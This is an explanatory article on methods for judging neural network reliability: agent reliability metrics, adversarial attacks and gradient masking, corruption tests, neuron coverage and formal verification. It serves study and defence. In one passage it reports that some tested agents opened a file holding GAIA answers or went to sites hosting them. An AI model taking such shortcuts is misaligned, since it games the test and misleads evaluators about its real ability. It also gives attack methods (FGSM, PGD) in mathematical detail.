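# Vulnerability assessment, safety assessment and layer visualisation as methods for evaluating AI reliability

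## What reliability means and what the three methods examine

Neural networks read medical scans, help to steer cars and, as language models, write code and deal with customers. Anyone who wants to rely on one needs some idea of how it will fail and with what consequences. Practitioners mostly use three methods. Vulnerability assessment is a systematic search for inputs or conditions under which a model fails. Safety assessment is a judgement of whether a system's failures could cause unacceptable harm in use. Layer visualisation is any picture or plot computed from the numbers inside the network. The methods come from different professions (computer security, safety engineering and machine learning research), and people can easily mistake a good result from one for a good result from all three.

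### A small network

Take a classifier that sorts chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Its input is an image of 64 by 64 pixels, which makes 4,096 brightness values. The network passes these values through a series of layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones. A layer consists of units, also called neurons. In a typical unit the computation multiplies each incoming number *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and replaces a negative total with zero:

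activation = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

The result is the unit's activation for that image. Image networks are often convolutional. A unit in such a network, called a "channel", applies one small grid of weights at every position in the image, so its activations map where some pattern occurs. The last layer produces two scores, and a formula turns them into confidences that add up to one, such as 0.92 for pneumonia and 0.08 for no pneumonia.

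Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error on labelled images. Each step uses a gradient, which is the rate at which one number changes when another changes slightly. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the pneumonia score by 0.002, the gradient of the score with respect to that pixel is 0.2. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights, while much of vulnerability assessment and layer visualisation uses gradients with respect to the pixels. An attacker can use these to shift each pixel in the direction that increases the error, and someone making a heat map can use them to colour the most influential pixels brightest.

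That calculation requires access to the weights. A black-box test uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so the tester submits X-rays and reads the answers. A white-box test also uses the weights or activations. Layer visualisation is always white-box, while a search for failures can be either.

### Reliability and its neighbours

Suppose the X-ray classifier gets 99% of its test images right, and the 1% it gets wrong are all the images from one hospital, whose scanner reverses dark and light. Is the classifier reliable?

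Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system does its intended job without failure, for a stated period and under stated operating conditions (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*). Computing that probability requires deciding what counts as a failure, which conditions are covered, and which inputs the system will meet and how often (its operational profile). For a service that receives images from all the hospitals in the same proportions as the test, and in random order, the chance of getting through 100 images without an error is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. At the hospital with the odd scanner, the chance is zero. At any other hospital, judging by this test, it is close to 100%. The test gives one accuracy figure for all three situations because accuracy is measured on a particular test set, whereas reliability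 depends on how the model is used.

The inverted scans also expose a vulnerability, which is a weakness that some input or circumstance can turn into a failure, with or without an attacker. Robustness is narrower and means that performance holds up when inputs or surroundings change. This classifier is not robust to a change of scanner. Security concerns people who want to cause a failure, such as a fraudster who inverts scans to support an insurance claim. Safety depends on the consequences of a failure. The inverted scans may waste some time and annoy staff if a radiologist reads every image anyway, but patients may die if the hospital sends them home based on the classifier's output alone. An unreliable system can therefore be safe enough, while a system that fails once in a million uses can be unsafe if that one failure kills many people.

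### Measuring reliability in AI agents

The engineers' definition is hard to apply to AI agents, which are language models set up to carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a booking database. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University point out that an agent can reach the right outcome by an unsafe route, which makes "failure" ambiguous. They add that nobody can list in advance the web pages and instructions an agent will meet, and that the software around it keeps changing. They instead measure behaviours that engineers in aviation, nuclear power, car making and other safety-critical industries already look for, and they acknowledge that this is a working substitute for the formal definition. The substitute has four dimensions and twelve metrics, all on a scale from 0 to 1.

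| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Trajectory, by type | Whether runs use the same mix of actions |
| | Trajectory, by order | Whether runs take the actions in the same order |
| | Resource | Whether runs cost similar time and money |
| Robustness | Fault | Accuracy kept when tools return errors |
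| | Environment | Accuracy kept when data formats or tool interfaces change |
| | Prompt | Accuracy kept when the instruction is reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether 80% confidence goes with 80% success |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | Squared gap between confidence and outcome, subtracted from 1 |
| Safety | Compliance | Whether the agent keeps to stated rules |
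| | Harm severity | How bad the consequences of violations are |

Outcome consistency shows how the metrics differ from accuracy. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs at a task, it scores (2*p* − 1)². Five successes in five runs give 1, and so do five failures. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. (The first version of the paper contained a statistical slip that gave zero to every task on which the runs disagreed at all; four readers spotted it, and the final version has the formula above.)

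The researchers ran each task from two benchmarks five times. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, including web browsing and file handling. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used only the 26 of its 50 airline tasks that an earlier audit had found free of errors. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 0.2, changed data formats, asked each agent afterwards how confident it was, and had a language model judge safety violations. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, covered 14 models. The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

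Over those 24 months, accuracy climbed steadily but reliability improved only a little overall, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. Calibration improved noticeably, but on GAIA the agents' confidence became no better at separating successes from failures. Most models handled broken tools well, but many still had trouble with reworded instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

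Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, still listed the same 15 agents in late November 2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the finding is not direct evidence about later models. The agents' accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and their overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Overall reliability is the average of the first three dimensions and excludes safety, because an average could hide rare but severe harm.

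The component scores are more informative than the total. Between the lowest-ranked and the highest-ranked agent, robustness differs by 0.02, consistency by 0.10 and predictability by 0.41. The predictability score matches the Brier score for every agent, and the Brier score depends partly on accuracy. For example, an agent that always reports full confidence gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy. Some of the modest gain in reliability therefore probably reflects higher accuracy, which if anything strengthens the finding.

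In *New Paper*, a companion essay on the first version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that their choice of metrics is partly subjective. They also concede that reliability may be improving more slowly than accuracy without being slow in absolute terms, because a straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They doubt that progress will be linear, since they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. They also consider the objection that a sufficiently accurate agent needs no separate reliability score. They reply that for unsupervised, high-stakes work this would hold only at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and the best agent on the dashboard is at 80%. The tests were also flawed, because some agents could open a file that contained the GAIA answers, or went straight to websites that hosted them, until the team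 closed these routes for the final version.

The disturbances in this study imitate ordinary variation and accidents, and the study does not include deliberate attempts to make the agents fail.

### What goes into each method and what comes out

Vulnerability assessment starts with a model and a threat model, which is a description of what an attacker knows, can change and wants to achieve. For the X-ray classifier, the threat model might assume that the attacker knows all the weights and can change each pixel's brightness by at most 1%. The assessment produces a set of failures and a rate, such as the share of images on which the attack succeeded. The failures are often adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly and deliberately so that the model gets them wrong.

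A safety assessment covers the model's use as well as the model itself. The assessor has to know who acts on the classifier's answer, what happens to a patient whose pneumonia it misses, how often such misses are likely and whether anyone would notice in time. The other two methods can contribute evidence. The assessor then judges whether the model is safe enough for a stated use. Developers may present this judgement as a safety case, which is a structured argument with supporting evidence.

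Layer visualisation takes a network's weights, usually together with one or more images, and produces a picture. The picture may be a heat map of the pixels said to account for an answer, an image built to activate one unit as strongly as possible, or a plain display of the activations in a layer. There is no pass or fail threshold for the picture, and a person has to interpret it.

None of these methods is certain to find the inverted scans. A search limited to 1% changes in brightness will never produce one. A heat map could correctly highlight the lungs even when the network gets the image wrong. An assessor will ask about scanner settings only after thinking of them or seeing test results broken down by hospital.

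### Tools that combine the methods

Several groups have combined two or more of the methods in one tool. Echeberria-Barrio, Gorricho and colleagues (2024), in *NeuralSentinel*, describe a tool from the Spanish research centre Vicomtech that offers three gradient-based attacks, three defences and a view of individual units, with an interface for non-experts. The user picks an attack and its strength, and gets the accuracy before and after, a measure of how similar the altered images are to the originals, and a grade that is higher when the attack fools the model with little visible change. The unit view lists the units whose activity differs most between two classes. In the published example, unit 28 is active for 73% of the images in one class and 20% in the other. The tool then plots how such units respond as the attack proceeds.

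Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues tested NeuralSentinel at a hackathon with 20 participants from six countries. Six of the 17 challenges used the tool, including one in which participants looked for the attack settings with the best grade. Participants found the tool easy to use, and asked for some training beforehand and better graphs. The team acknowledges that 20 people are not enough for a full validation. A larger gap is that they report participants' satisfaction but not whether anyone understood the model's reliability more accurately after using the tool. The model's purpose is also unclear, because the paper calls it a skin cancer detector but links to a dataset of microscope images of breast tissue. This discrepancy would have to be resolved before a safety assessment could start.

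*AI-Compass* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) goes further towards an overall score. The tool's five modules assess ordinary performance, performance on corrupted data, resistance to attack, interpretability, and how many parameters a network can lose before its accuracy drops. Zhu and colleagues compared two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, on a standard set of small photographs. ResNet-50 was more accurate (79% against 73%), though added noise cut both to about 40%. White-box attacks, in which the attacker has the network's weights, succeeded 93% of the time against ResNet-50 and 91% against VGG-16. The tool's black-box attacks build adversarial examples on a different network and try them on the target. Zhu and colleagues consider these more realistic, since weights seldom leak. VGG-16 also resisted these attacks somewhat better.

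The tool presents these results in a chart that gives the better model five points per module, and ResNet-50 wins every module except resistance to attack. The points only rank the models being compared, so a network that fails under nine attacks in ten still gets five points for robustness if its rival is slightly worse. The interpretability result is also doubtful. The test adds pixels to a blank image, or deletes them from the original, in the order that a heat map ranks them; a good map should give a high insertion score and a low deletion score. Zhu and colleagues write that ResNet-50 is better on both, but their table gives it the worse average deletion score, 0.032 against 0.025.

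The third tool comes from the car industry. ARRK Engineering's *Artificial intelligence in the automotive industry* presents a program that displays each layer of a convolutional network while it processes video, with up to about 10,000 activation maps at some five frames per second. The user can strengthen, weaken or switch off individual units and see how the answer changes. *Convolutional Neural Networks* (Butcher, 2021), a trade-press report written largely in the company's words, promises a "reliable statement" on how important or harmful each unit is for recognising objects.

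The research behind that promise is more modest. *Neural Criticality* (Diviš and Hrúz, 2021) borrowed the idea of a single point of failure from safety engineering. Diviš and Hrúz switched off one unit at a time and recorded how much confidence the network lost in the right answer, with a higher score if the answer changed. They tested four general-purpose image classifiers, none built for driving, on two classes, "street sign" and "mountain bike", with 150 images each. In two compact networks, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, switching off one unit in an early layer could change the answer. VGG16 and ResNet50V2 were much more stable. But every test image was one the network already classified with more than 80% confidence, so the scores are weak evidence about difficult scenes. Diviš and Hrúz had also supposed that attacks work only through the critical units, but switching those units off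 generally failed to restore accuracy on attacked images.

A car also has to locate objects, which the 2021 tool could not yet handle. Diviš, Schuster and Hrúz (2022) extended the measure to object detection networks in *Neural Criticality Metric for Object Detection Deep Neural Networks* and found that removing a single unit could make detection markedly worse or better. Diviš and Hrúz set the threshold for how much loss counts as critical to zero in their own experiments and left the value for real use to a hazard and risk assessment.

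## Searching for inputs that make a network fail

Zhu and colleagues found that white-box attacks succeeded 93% of the time against ResNet-50. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how far the attacks could alter each image. With no limit, an attacker could replace a photograph of a frog with one of a truck, and a classifier that correctly recognised the truck would be counted as failing. Before the search starts, an assessor therefore decides what the attacker knows and wants, how much of the input may change, which attacks to run and how to score the result.

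### Setting up the test

A search for failures starts with a threat model, which specifies the attacker's access and goal. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access: white-box, black-box with a confidence for every class, and black-box with only the final answer. The goal may be any wrong answer or a particular one, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. Researchers usually assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the system and plenty of computing power. They took this convention from cryptography, where a defence counts as weak if it works only while its design stays secret.

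Most image tests set a maximum ε (epsilon) for the change to any single pixel. For CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 3%. Other tests limit the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which permits either a large change to a few pixels or a tiny change to many. Both limits are crude substitutes for the requirement that a person would still give the image the same label. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can alter the pixels along an edge by far more than 3%, though hardly anyone would notice.

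The attack itself is a maximisation problem. If *x* is the image, *y* its correct label, *f* the network and δ (delta) the change, the attacker looks for the δ that will

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*), subject to |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel *j*

Here *L* is the loss, which is usually minus the natural logarithm of the network's confidence in the correct class. A confidence of 0.92 gives a loss of 0.08, and a confidence of 0.08 gives 2.53. An attack adjusts the image to raise this loss, which training had lowered by adjusting the weights.

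The score is usually robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under the attacks tried. If a network classifies 920 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack then fools it on 400 of those, its robust accuracy is 52% (520 of 1,000) and the attack success rate is 43% (400 of 920). People publish both figures, so it is worth checking which one a report gives.

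### From one step to many

A linear classifier shows why such small changes can matter. Imagine one that tells handwritten threes from sevens in images of 28 by 28 pixels, which makes 784 pixels. It multiplies each pixel by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds everything up together with a constant, and answers "three" if the total is positive. An attacker who may change each pixel by 0.1 darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. (This ignores pixels that are already fully black or white.) Each pixel lowers the score by only 0.001, but all of them lower it together:

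784 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.784

A three with a score of 0.5 ends up at −0.284, and the classifier answers "seven".

Random changes of the same size have much less effect because most of them cancel out. Their total is typically around 0.001 × √784, or 0.028, so the deliberate change has 28 times the effect. This ratio grows with the square root of the number of pixels and would be 64 for the 4,096-pixel X-ray. A classifier can therefore pass many tests with random noise and still misclassify an image altered by someone who knows its weights.

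Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy turned this reasoning into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in 2015. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, keeps only its sign, and moves each pixel by the full allowance in that direction:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*)

This is the best possible attack on the linear classifier. A network with many layers is not linear, and its gradient is accurate only close to the image where the attacker computed it, so a single large step can overshoot.

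Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead, and computes the gradient afresh after each one:

*x*ᵢ₊₁ = *P*(*x*ᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*)))

The step size is α (alpha), and *P* is the projection, which moves any pixel beyond the limit back to it. For example, a pixel might have an original value of 0.50, a limit of 0.03 and steps of 0.01. The attack begins at a random point within the limit, say 0.51. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the pixel moves to 0.52 and then 0.53, where the projection keeps it. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used up to 20 steps of 0.15ε for a closely related attack, which is enough for a pixel to cross the whole permitted range.

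Madry and colleagues popularised PGD in 2017, both as a test and as a defence. The defence, adversarial training, consists of attacking the network throughout training and teaching it the correct labels for the attacked images. Robust accuracy under PGD then became a standard figure to publish. However, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out that this figure is sensitive to the attack's settings and the details of the code. Too few steps, or steps of the wrong size, make the same network look more robust.

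### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

An attack that finds a permitted change that fools the network proves that the network is vulnerable on that image, but an attack that finds nothing doesn't prove that the network is robust, because a better attack might succeed. The true robust accuracy, meaning the share of images on which no permitted change causes an error, therefore can't be higher than the accuracy measured under attack. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) treats attack tests as a source of upper bounds. Lower bounds require certificates, which are proofs that no permitted change to an image causes an error.

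A demonstration on 50 photographs shows how stronger attacks lower the bound. Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* reproduces it from the software instructions for RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers. An adversarially trained network classifies 46 of the 50 images correctly. A simple PGD attack reduces that to 29, or 58%. A stronger version of PGD leaves 27 correct, and a second attack of that type brings the number down to 26, or 52%. The same network scores higher on the leaderboard, at 59.53%, despite an even stronger set of attacks, because the leaderboard uses far more than 50 images. The bound holds only for the images tested, and a small sample adds its own error.

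The bound also depends on the attack respecting the limit. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* documents attack code that let pixels change by up to 160/255 when the limit was 8/255. When the attack was held to the limit, the defence it had supposedly broken kept some of its robustness. An assessor can catch such mistakes by measuring how much each image was changed. Other flaws are harder to spot. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, complain that many tests compare attacks on different models, with unverified code and unequal computing budgets.

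### Masked gradients

When a defence spoils the gradients that an attack needs, measured robustness can be much higher than true robustness. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it is easy to produce by accident. For example, multiplying all the weights and constants in a classifier's last layer by 100 doesn't change the ranking of the classes for any image, so the network has the same accuracy and the same adversarial examples as before. But if the correct class used to lead by 2 points, it now leads by 200, and the confidence in any other class is about 10⁻⁸⁷. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds that number to zero, so the loss and its gradient also become zero, and PGD has no direction in which to move. A tester who relied on PGD would report a large improvement even though the network is just as vulnerable as before.

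Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015, trained networks in a way that produced very large raw scores, and existing attacks mostly failed against them. Carlini and Wagner (2017) then designed attacks that used the raw scores instead of the confidences, and these succeeded against distilled networks 100% of the time.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of those seven completely and the other partly. Some of the defences included a step without a useful gradient, such as rounding the pixel values. The researchers ran this step normally but calculated the gradient as if a smooth function had replaced it. Other defences added randomness, so the researchers averaged the gradient over many runs.

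Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs for assessors. A one-step attack should not do better than one with many steps, nor a black-box attack better than a white-box one. Random guessing should not find failures that a gradient-based attack misses. An attack with no limit on the changes should succeed every time, since it could turn the image into anything. If one of these expectations fails, the attack is probably at fault, and its score is a poor measure of the network.

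Masking is still a problem in spiking neural networks, whose units emit discrete pulses that make gradients vanish or become inaccurate. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* reports that attacks succeeded much more often with better gradient estimates, and concludes that earlier work had significantly overestimated these networks' robustness.

The general remedy is an adaptive attack, which the tester designs for each defence. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to defeat 13 published defences, including some that had already undergone a supposedly adaptive evaluation. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that adaptive attackers had broken 12 published defences for language models, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

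### AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

Designing a new attack for every defence takes skill and time, and it makes scores hard to compare. Croce and Hein offered a standard alternative in 2020. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them:

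- Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, looks for any wrong answer.
- A targeted Auto-PGD aims at particular wrong classes. Its loss depends on ratios between the raw scores, so multiplying all the scores by 100 has no effect on it.
- FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.
- Square Attack is a black-box attack. It tries random changes to square patches of the image, keeps those that help, and needs no gradient at all.

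Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended models. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool.

RobustBench ranks defended networks by the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found for them. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and 0% under AutoAttack. The first-placed network, from 2024, scores 93.68% and 73.71%. The network that Madry and colleagues trained with PGD has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, so there has been progress, but changes of about 3% or less still turn the best entry's answer from right to wrong on about a fifth of the images. Four published defences score below 2%. The leading figures are lower on harder benchmarks. RobustBench gives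 42.66% for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and Ecosyste.ms lists 59.68% for the larger photographs of ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255.

These figures are still upper bounds, and RobustBench invites outsiders to lower them. The figure for one defence with an unusual activation rule fell from 18.50% under AutoAttack to 7.40% after a longer run of Square Attack. The most instructive corrections concern components that developers added to networks already on the leaderboard.

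| Addition | Original network | With the addition, under AutoAttack | With the addition, lowest known score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block (CIFAR-10) | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, larger network (CIFAR-10) | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, smaller network (CIFAR-10) | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse (CIFAR-100) | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse is an operator that removes small variations in a layer's activations. It seemed to raise accuracy under AutoAttack by between one and two points. But when attackers replaced the operator's gradient with an approximation, as Athalye and colleagues had done with rounding, each network did slightly worse than the original without it. The neural ODE block passes the activations through a differential equation. Adversarial examples built on the network without the block also fooled the network with it. In all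 four cases, the apparent gain had come from making AutoAttack less effective.

To keep such cases rare, the leaderboard restricts which defences may enter. A network must have gradients that are generally not zero, give the same output each time for the same input, and answer without running an optimisation procedure. According to RobustBench, defences that break these rules often hinder gradient-based attacks without making the network much more robust.

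A defence can apparently follow all three rules and still cause AutoAttack to overestimate its robustness. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied networks with a "dummy" class for every real one, such as "frog" and "dummy frog". In training, the network learns to put attacked frogs in the dummy frog class, and in use it reports either class as "frog". AutoAttack lowers the score for "frog" until another class overtakes it. The dummy is the easiest class to raise, so the final answer is still correct. Yu and colleagues wrote an attack that lowers both scores at once. Robust accuracy for a leading defence of this type fell from 58.61% to 29.52%. One such network scored 71.72% under an attack by Carlini and Wagner, 60.64% under PGD, 56.80% under AutoAttack and 26.42% under the strongest version of their attack.

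AutoAttack may also have been overtaken as a general-purpose tool. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* reports an attack that succeeded more often than AutoAttack on 105 robust models while running the networks 38 times less. If a network scores poorly against AutoAttack, an assessor can reasonably treat the result as settled, but a good score is a reason to try an attack designed for that network's defence.

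Robust networks are also less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 networks from the leaderboard with ordinary networks. The 98 CIFAR-10 networks with the 8/255 limit average 53.44% robust accuracy. On unaltered images, they are 12.0 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier and 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. Many of these comparisons use a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. Bunzel names a MeanSparse network as the most robust, at 75.28%, but this is the AutoAttack score that the better attack had lowered.

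Whether a robust network is worth its lower accuracy on unaltered images depends on how often attacks happen. The ordinary network on the leaderboard is 1.1 points more accurate on these images than the first-placed robust one, but gets nothing right under attack. A short calculation shows that the robust network makes fewer mistakes overall once attacks exceed about 1.5% of inputs. Against the best ordinary classifier, which reaches 99.50% on unaltered images, the break-even point is about 7%, assuming that this classifier also gets nothing right under attack. The assessor needs the operational profile to choose between them, because robust accuracy doesn't measure how often attacks happen.

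Each score also applies to only one kind of change. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks from the leaderboard using several measures of a change's size, and reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points.

### Blur, fog and other accidents

Most images that make a network fail in practice do not come from an attacker. Wang and colleagues distinguish adversarial robustness from corruption robustness, which concerns unintended changes such as blur, rain, snow, altered brightness, flipped images and faulty transmission. The X-rays from the scanner that reverses dark and light are an example of such corruption.

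A corruption test measures a network's accuracy on test images altered by a fixed list of distortions. The usual list for CIFAR-10, called CIFAR-10-C, contains types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage, each at five levels of severity. Unlike an attack, the test does not involve searching for the worst case, so the result is an average over the list. This average estimates accuracy in use only if the list resembles the conditions of use. A hospital, for example, would need a list that includes the distortions its own scanners produce rather than snow.

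The same network can differ widely in its robustness to attack and to corruption. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that scores 0% under AutoAttack classifies 73.46% of corrupted images correctly, compared with 92.78% for the best network on the corruption leaderboard. One adversarially trained network scores 66.56% under attack and 82.82% under corruption. According to the software's instructions, adversarial training generally helps on average across the corruptions.

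Fog is an exception. The same instructions, in Ecosyste.ms' copy, list results for four networks on 1,000 images with the most severe fog. The ordinary network gets 74.4% right, while three adversarially trained ones get 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Yin and colleagues (2019) explained that adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine detail, which noise disturbs, and more on broad, smooth patterns, which fog washes out. Random changes cancelled out in the linear example because they pushed the score in different directions. Fog alters whole regions of an image in the same way, so its effects need not cancel. It can also change pixels by much more than 8/255.

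An assessor who needs to know how a network performs in fog therefore has to test it on foggy images, and realistic fog is not simple to produce. The leaderboard's maintainers later added a second set of ImageNet corruptions that uses scene geometry so that, for example, distant objects can blur more than near ones. They did this partly because existing models might have become tuned to the first set.

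### Neuron coverage

Attacks and corruption lists both start from a particular kind of change to the input. Some researchers wanted to measure how thoroughly a set of tests exercises the whole network, whatever the change, so they borrowed the idea of code coverage from software testing. Code coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during the tests, and it matters because tests cannot reveal a bug in a line they never run.

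Applied directly to a neural network, code coverage is almost useless, because nearly every line of the program runs for every image. Pei and colleagues therefore proposed counting units in *DeepXplore* (2017). For a set of tests *T* and an activation threshold *t*,

neuron coverage = (number of units whose activation exceeds *t* for at least one test in *T*) ÷ (total number of units)

Suppose a network has four units. One X-ray activates the first and second units above the threshold, and another activates the second and third. Together they activate three of the four units, so coverage is 75%. An X-ray that activates the fourth unit would raise it to 100%. Full coverage is easy to reach with a low threshold and may be impossible with a high one.

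Ma and colleagues refined the idea in *DeepGauge* (2018). They record the range of each unit's activations on the training data and divide it into *k* sections. *k*-multisection coverage is the share of all these sections that the tests reach. Neuron boundary coverage counts activations above or below the recorded range, and strong neuron activation coverage counts only those above it.

These measures can guide a search as well as grade it. MindSpore's *AI Model Security Testing Design* describes how a testing module for MindSpore, an open-source machine learning framework, does this. The program picks an image and makes several variants, for instance by rotating it, blurring it or running FGSM or PGD. It discards variants that no longer show the same thing as the original and runs the network on the rest. If the network classifies a variant correctly and the variant increases coverage, the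 program adds it to the queue of images for the next round, which moves the search towards activations that earlier tests did not produce. The program records the network's wrong answers in a report.

Coverage is a weaker test for a neural network than for code. A faulty line of code often produces an error when it runs, but a network rarely has a fault in one place, because its answer depends on many units together. Four units that are each either on or off have 16 possible combinations, and the X-rays in the example reach full coverage with only three of them. An adversarial example may also activate only units that ordinary images have already covered.

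Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested whether raising coverage leads to better tests. They added a term to existing attack algorithms that rewarded activating a more varied set of units, then compared the resulting test sets. Test sets with higher coverage detected fewer failures, contained images that looked less natural, and produced wrong answers concentrated in fewer classes. This is strong evidence against using coverage as a target for generating tests, but weaker evidence against using it to describe an existing test set, because the extra term diverted the attacks from their original goal of causing errors.

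Yan and colleagues (2020) also found that coverage-guided search exposed fewer failures than gradient-based attacks and was less useful for improving the network afterwards. Yang and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with a larger model and higher-resolution images and confirmed the result. They also confirmed that retraining a network on the failures found by gradient-based attacks did not repair those found by coverage-guided search. The two methods evidently find different weaknesses, so a tester who has already run PGD may still learn something from a coverage-guided search.

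Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023) accepted much of the criticism and blamed counting units one at a time. Their replacement measures how the activations of a whole layer are distributed across the test set, including how units vary together. They found that it correlated well with test-set diversity and that searches guided by it exposed more varied errors. Diversity helps find failures, but a diverse test set that exposes none does not show how often the network will fail in use.

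## Proving that no failure exists within set limits

Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that no input in a stated set makes the network fail, which a failed attack cannot show. The set is usually far too large to test one input at a time. But all the images whose pixels each differ from those of a given photograph by at most 3% form a box with one dimension per pixel, and a program called a verifier can calculate limits on the network's outputs anywhere in that box.

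### What a proof adds to a failed search

A verification problem consists of a network, a region of permitted inputs and a property that the output must have for every input in the region, such as "the score for *frog* is the highest". *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that verifiers usually look for an input that violates the property. The verifier either proves the property by showing that no such input can exist or finds one and returns it as a counterexample. Some runs end without a proof or a counterexample because time runs out or the method is too coarse.

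*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it proves every true property. If a user treats every failed search by an attack as a proof of robustness, the attack is a complete but unsound verifier, because it passes all the robust images but also some fragile ones.

Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and proofs give a lower bound. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a CIFAR-10 network trained to make proofs possible. It classifies 57.19% of 10,000 test images correctly. With changes restricted to the usual limit of 8/255, a verifier proved that no permitted change could cause an error on 35.49% of the images, and it ran out of time on 1.34%. For the rest, either the network was already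 wrong or a permitted change fooled it. True robust accuracy on these images is therefore between 35.49% and 36.83%, regardless of what attacks are invented later. This provability comes with a large loss of accuracy, since the network scores about 36 percentage points below the RobustBench leader on unaltered images.

### Exact methods

Most verifiers are designed for ReLU (rectified linear unit), the step that replaces a negative total with zero. A unit is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs its total. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can find its lowest possible output. However, 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many for a verifier to try.

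Katz and colleagues reduced the work with a solver that they presented in *Reluplex* (2017). It is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a list of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) outlines the procedure. The solver starts with the simplex algorithm for linear conditions and temporarily allows a ReLU's output to differ from the value its input requires. It then repairs these mismatches. The repairs are often enough, and the solver splits a unit into its "on" and "off" cases only when they are not.

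Mixed-integer programming expresses the same choice with a switch *a* that must be 0 or 1. If a unit's total *z* lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, its output *h* has to satisfy

*h* ≥ 0, *h* ≥ *z*, *h* ≤ *u* · *a*, *h* ≤ *z* − *l* · (1 − *a*)

These conditions force *h* to equal *z* when *a* = 1. When *a* = 0, they force *h* to be zero and *z* to be zero or less. A general-purpose optimiser can then search all inputs and switch settings for the worst output.

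Both approaches can give a definite answer, but Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that every known exact method can take exponentially longer as the network grows.

### Bounding each layer

A faster approach is to calculate limits on what each layer can produce and pass them on to the next. Take a network with two inputs, *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, each of which may change by 0.1:

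*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂), *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

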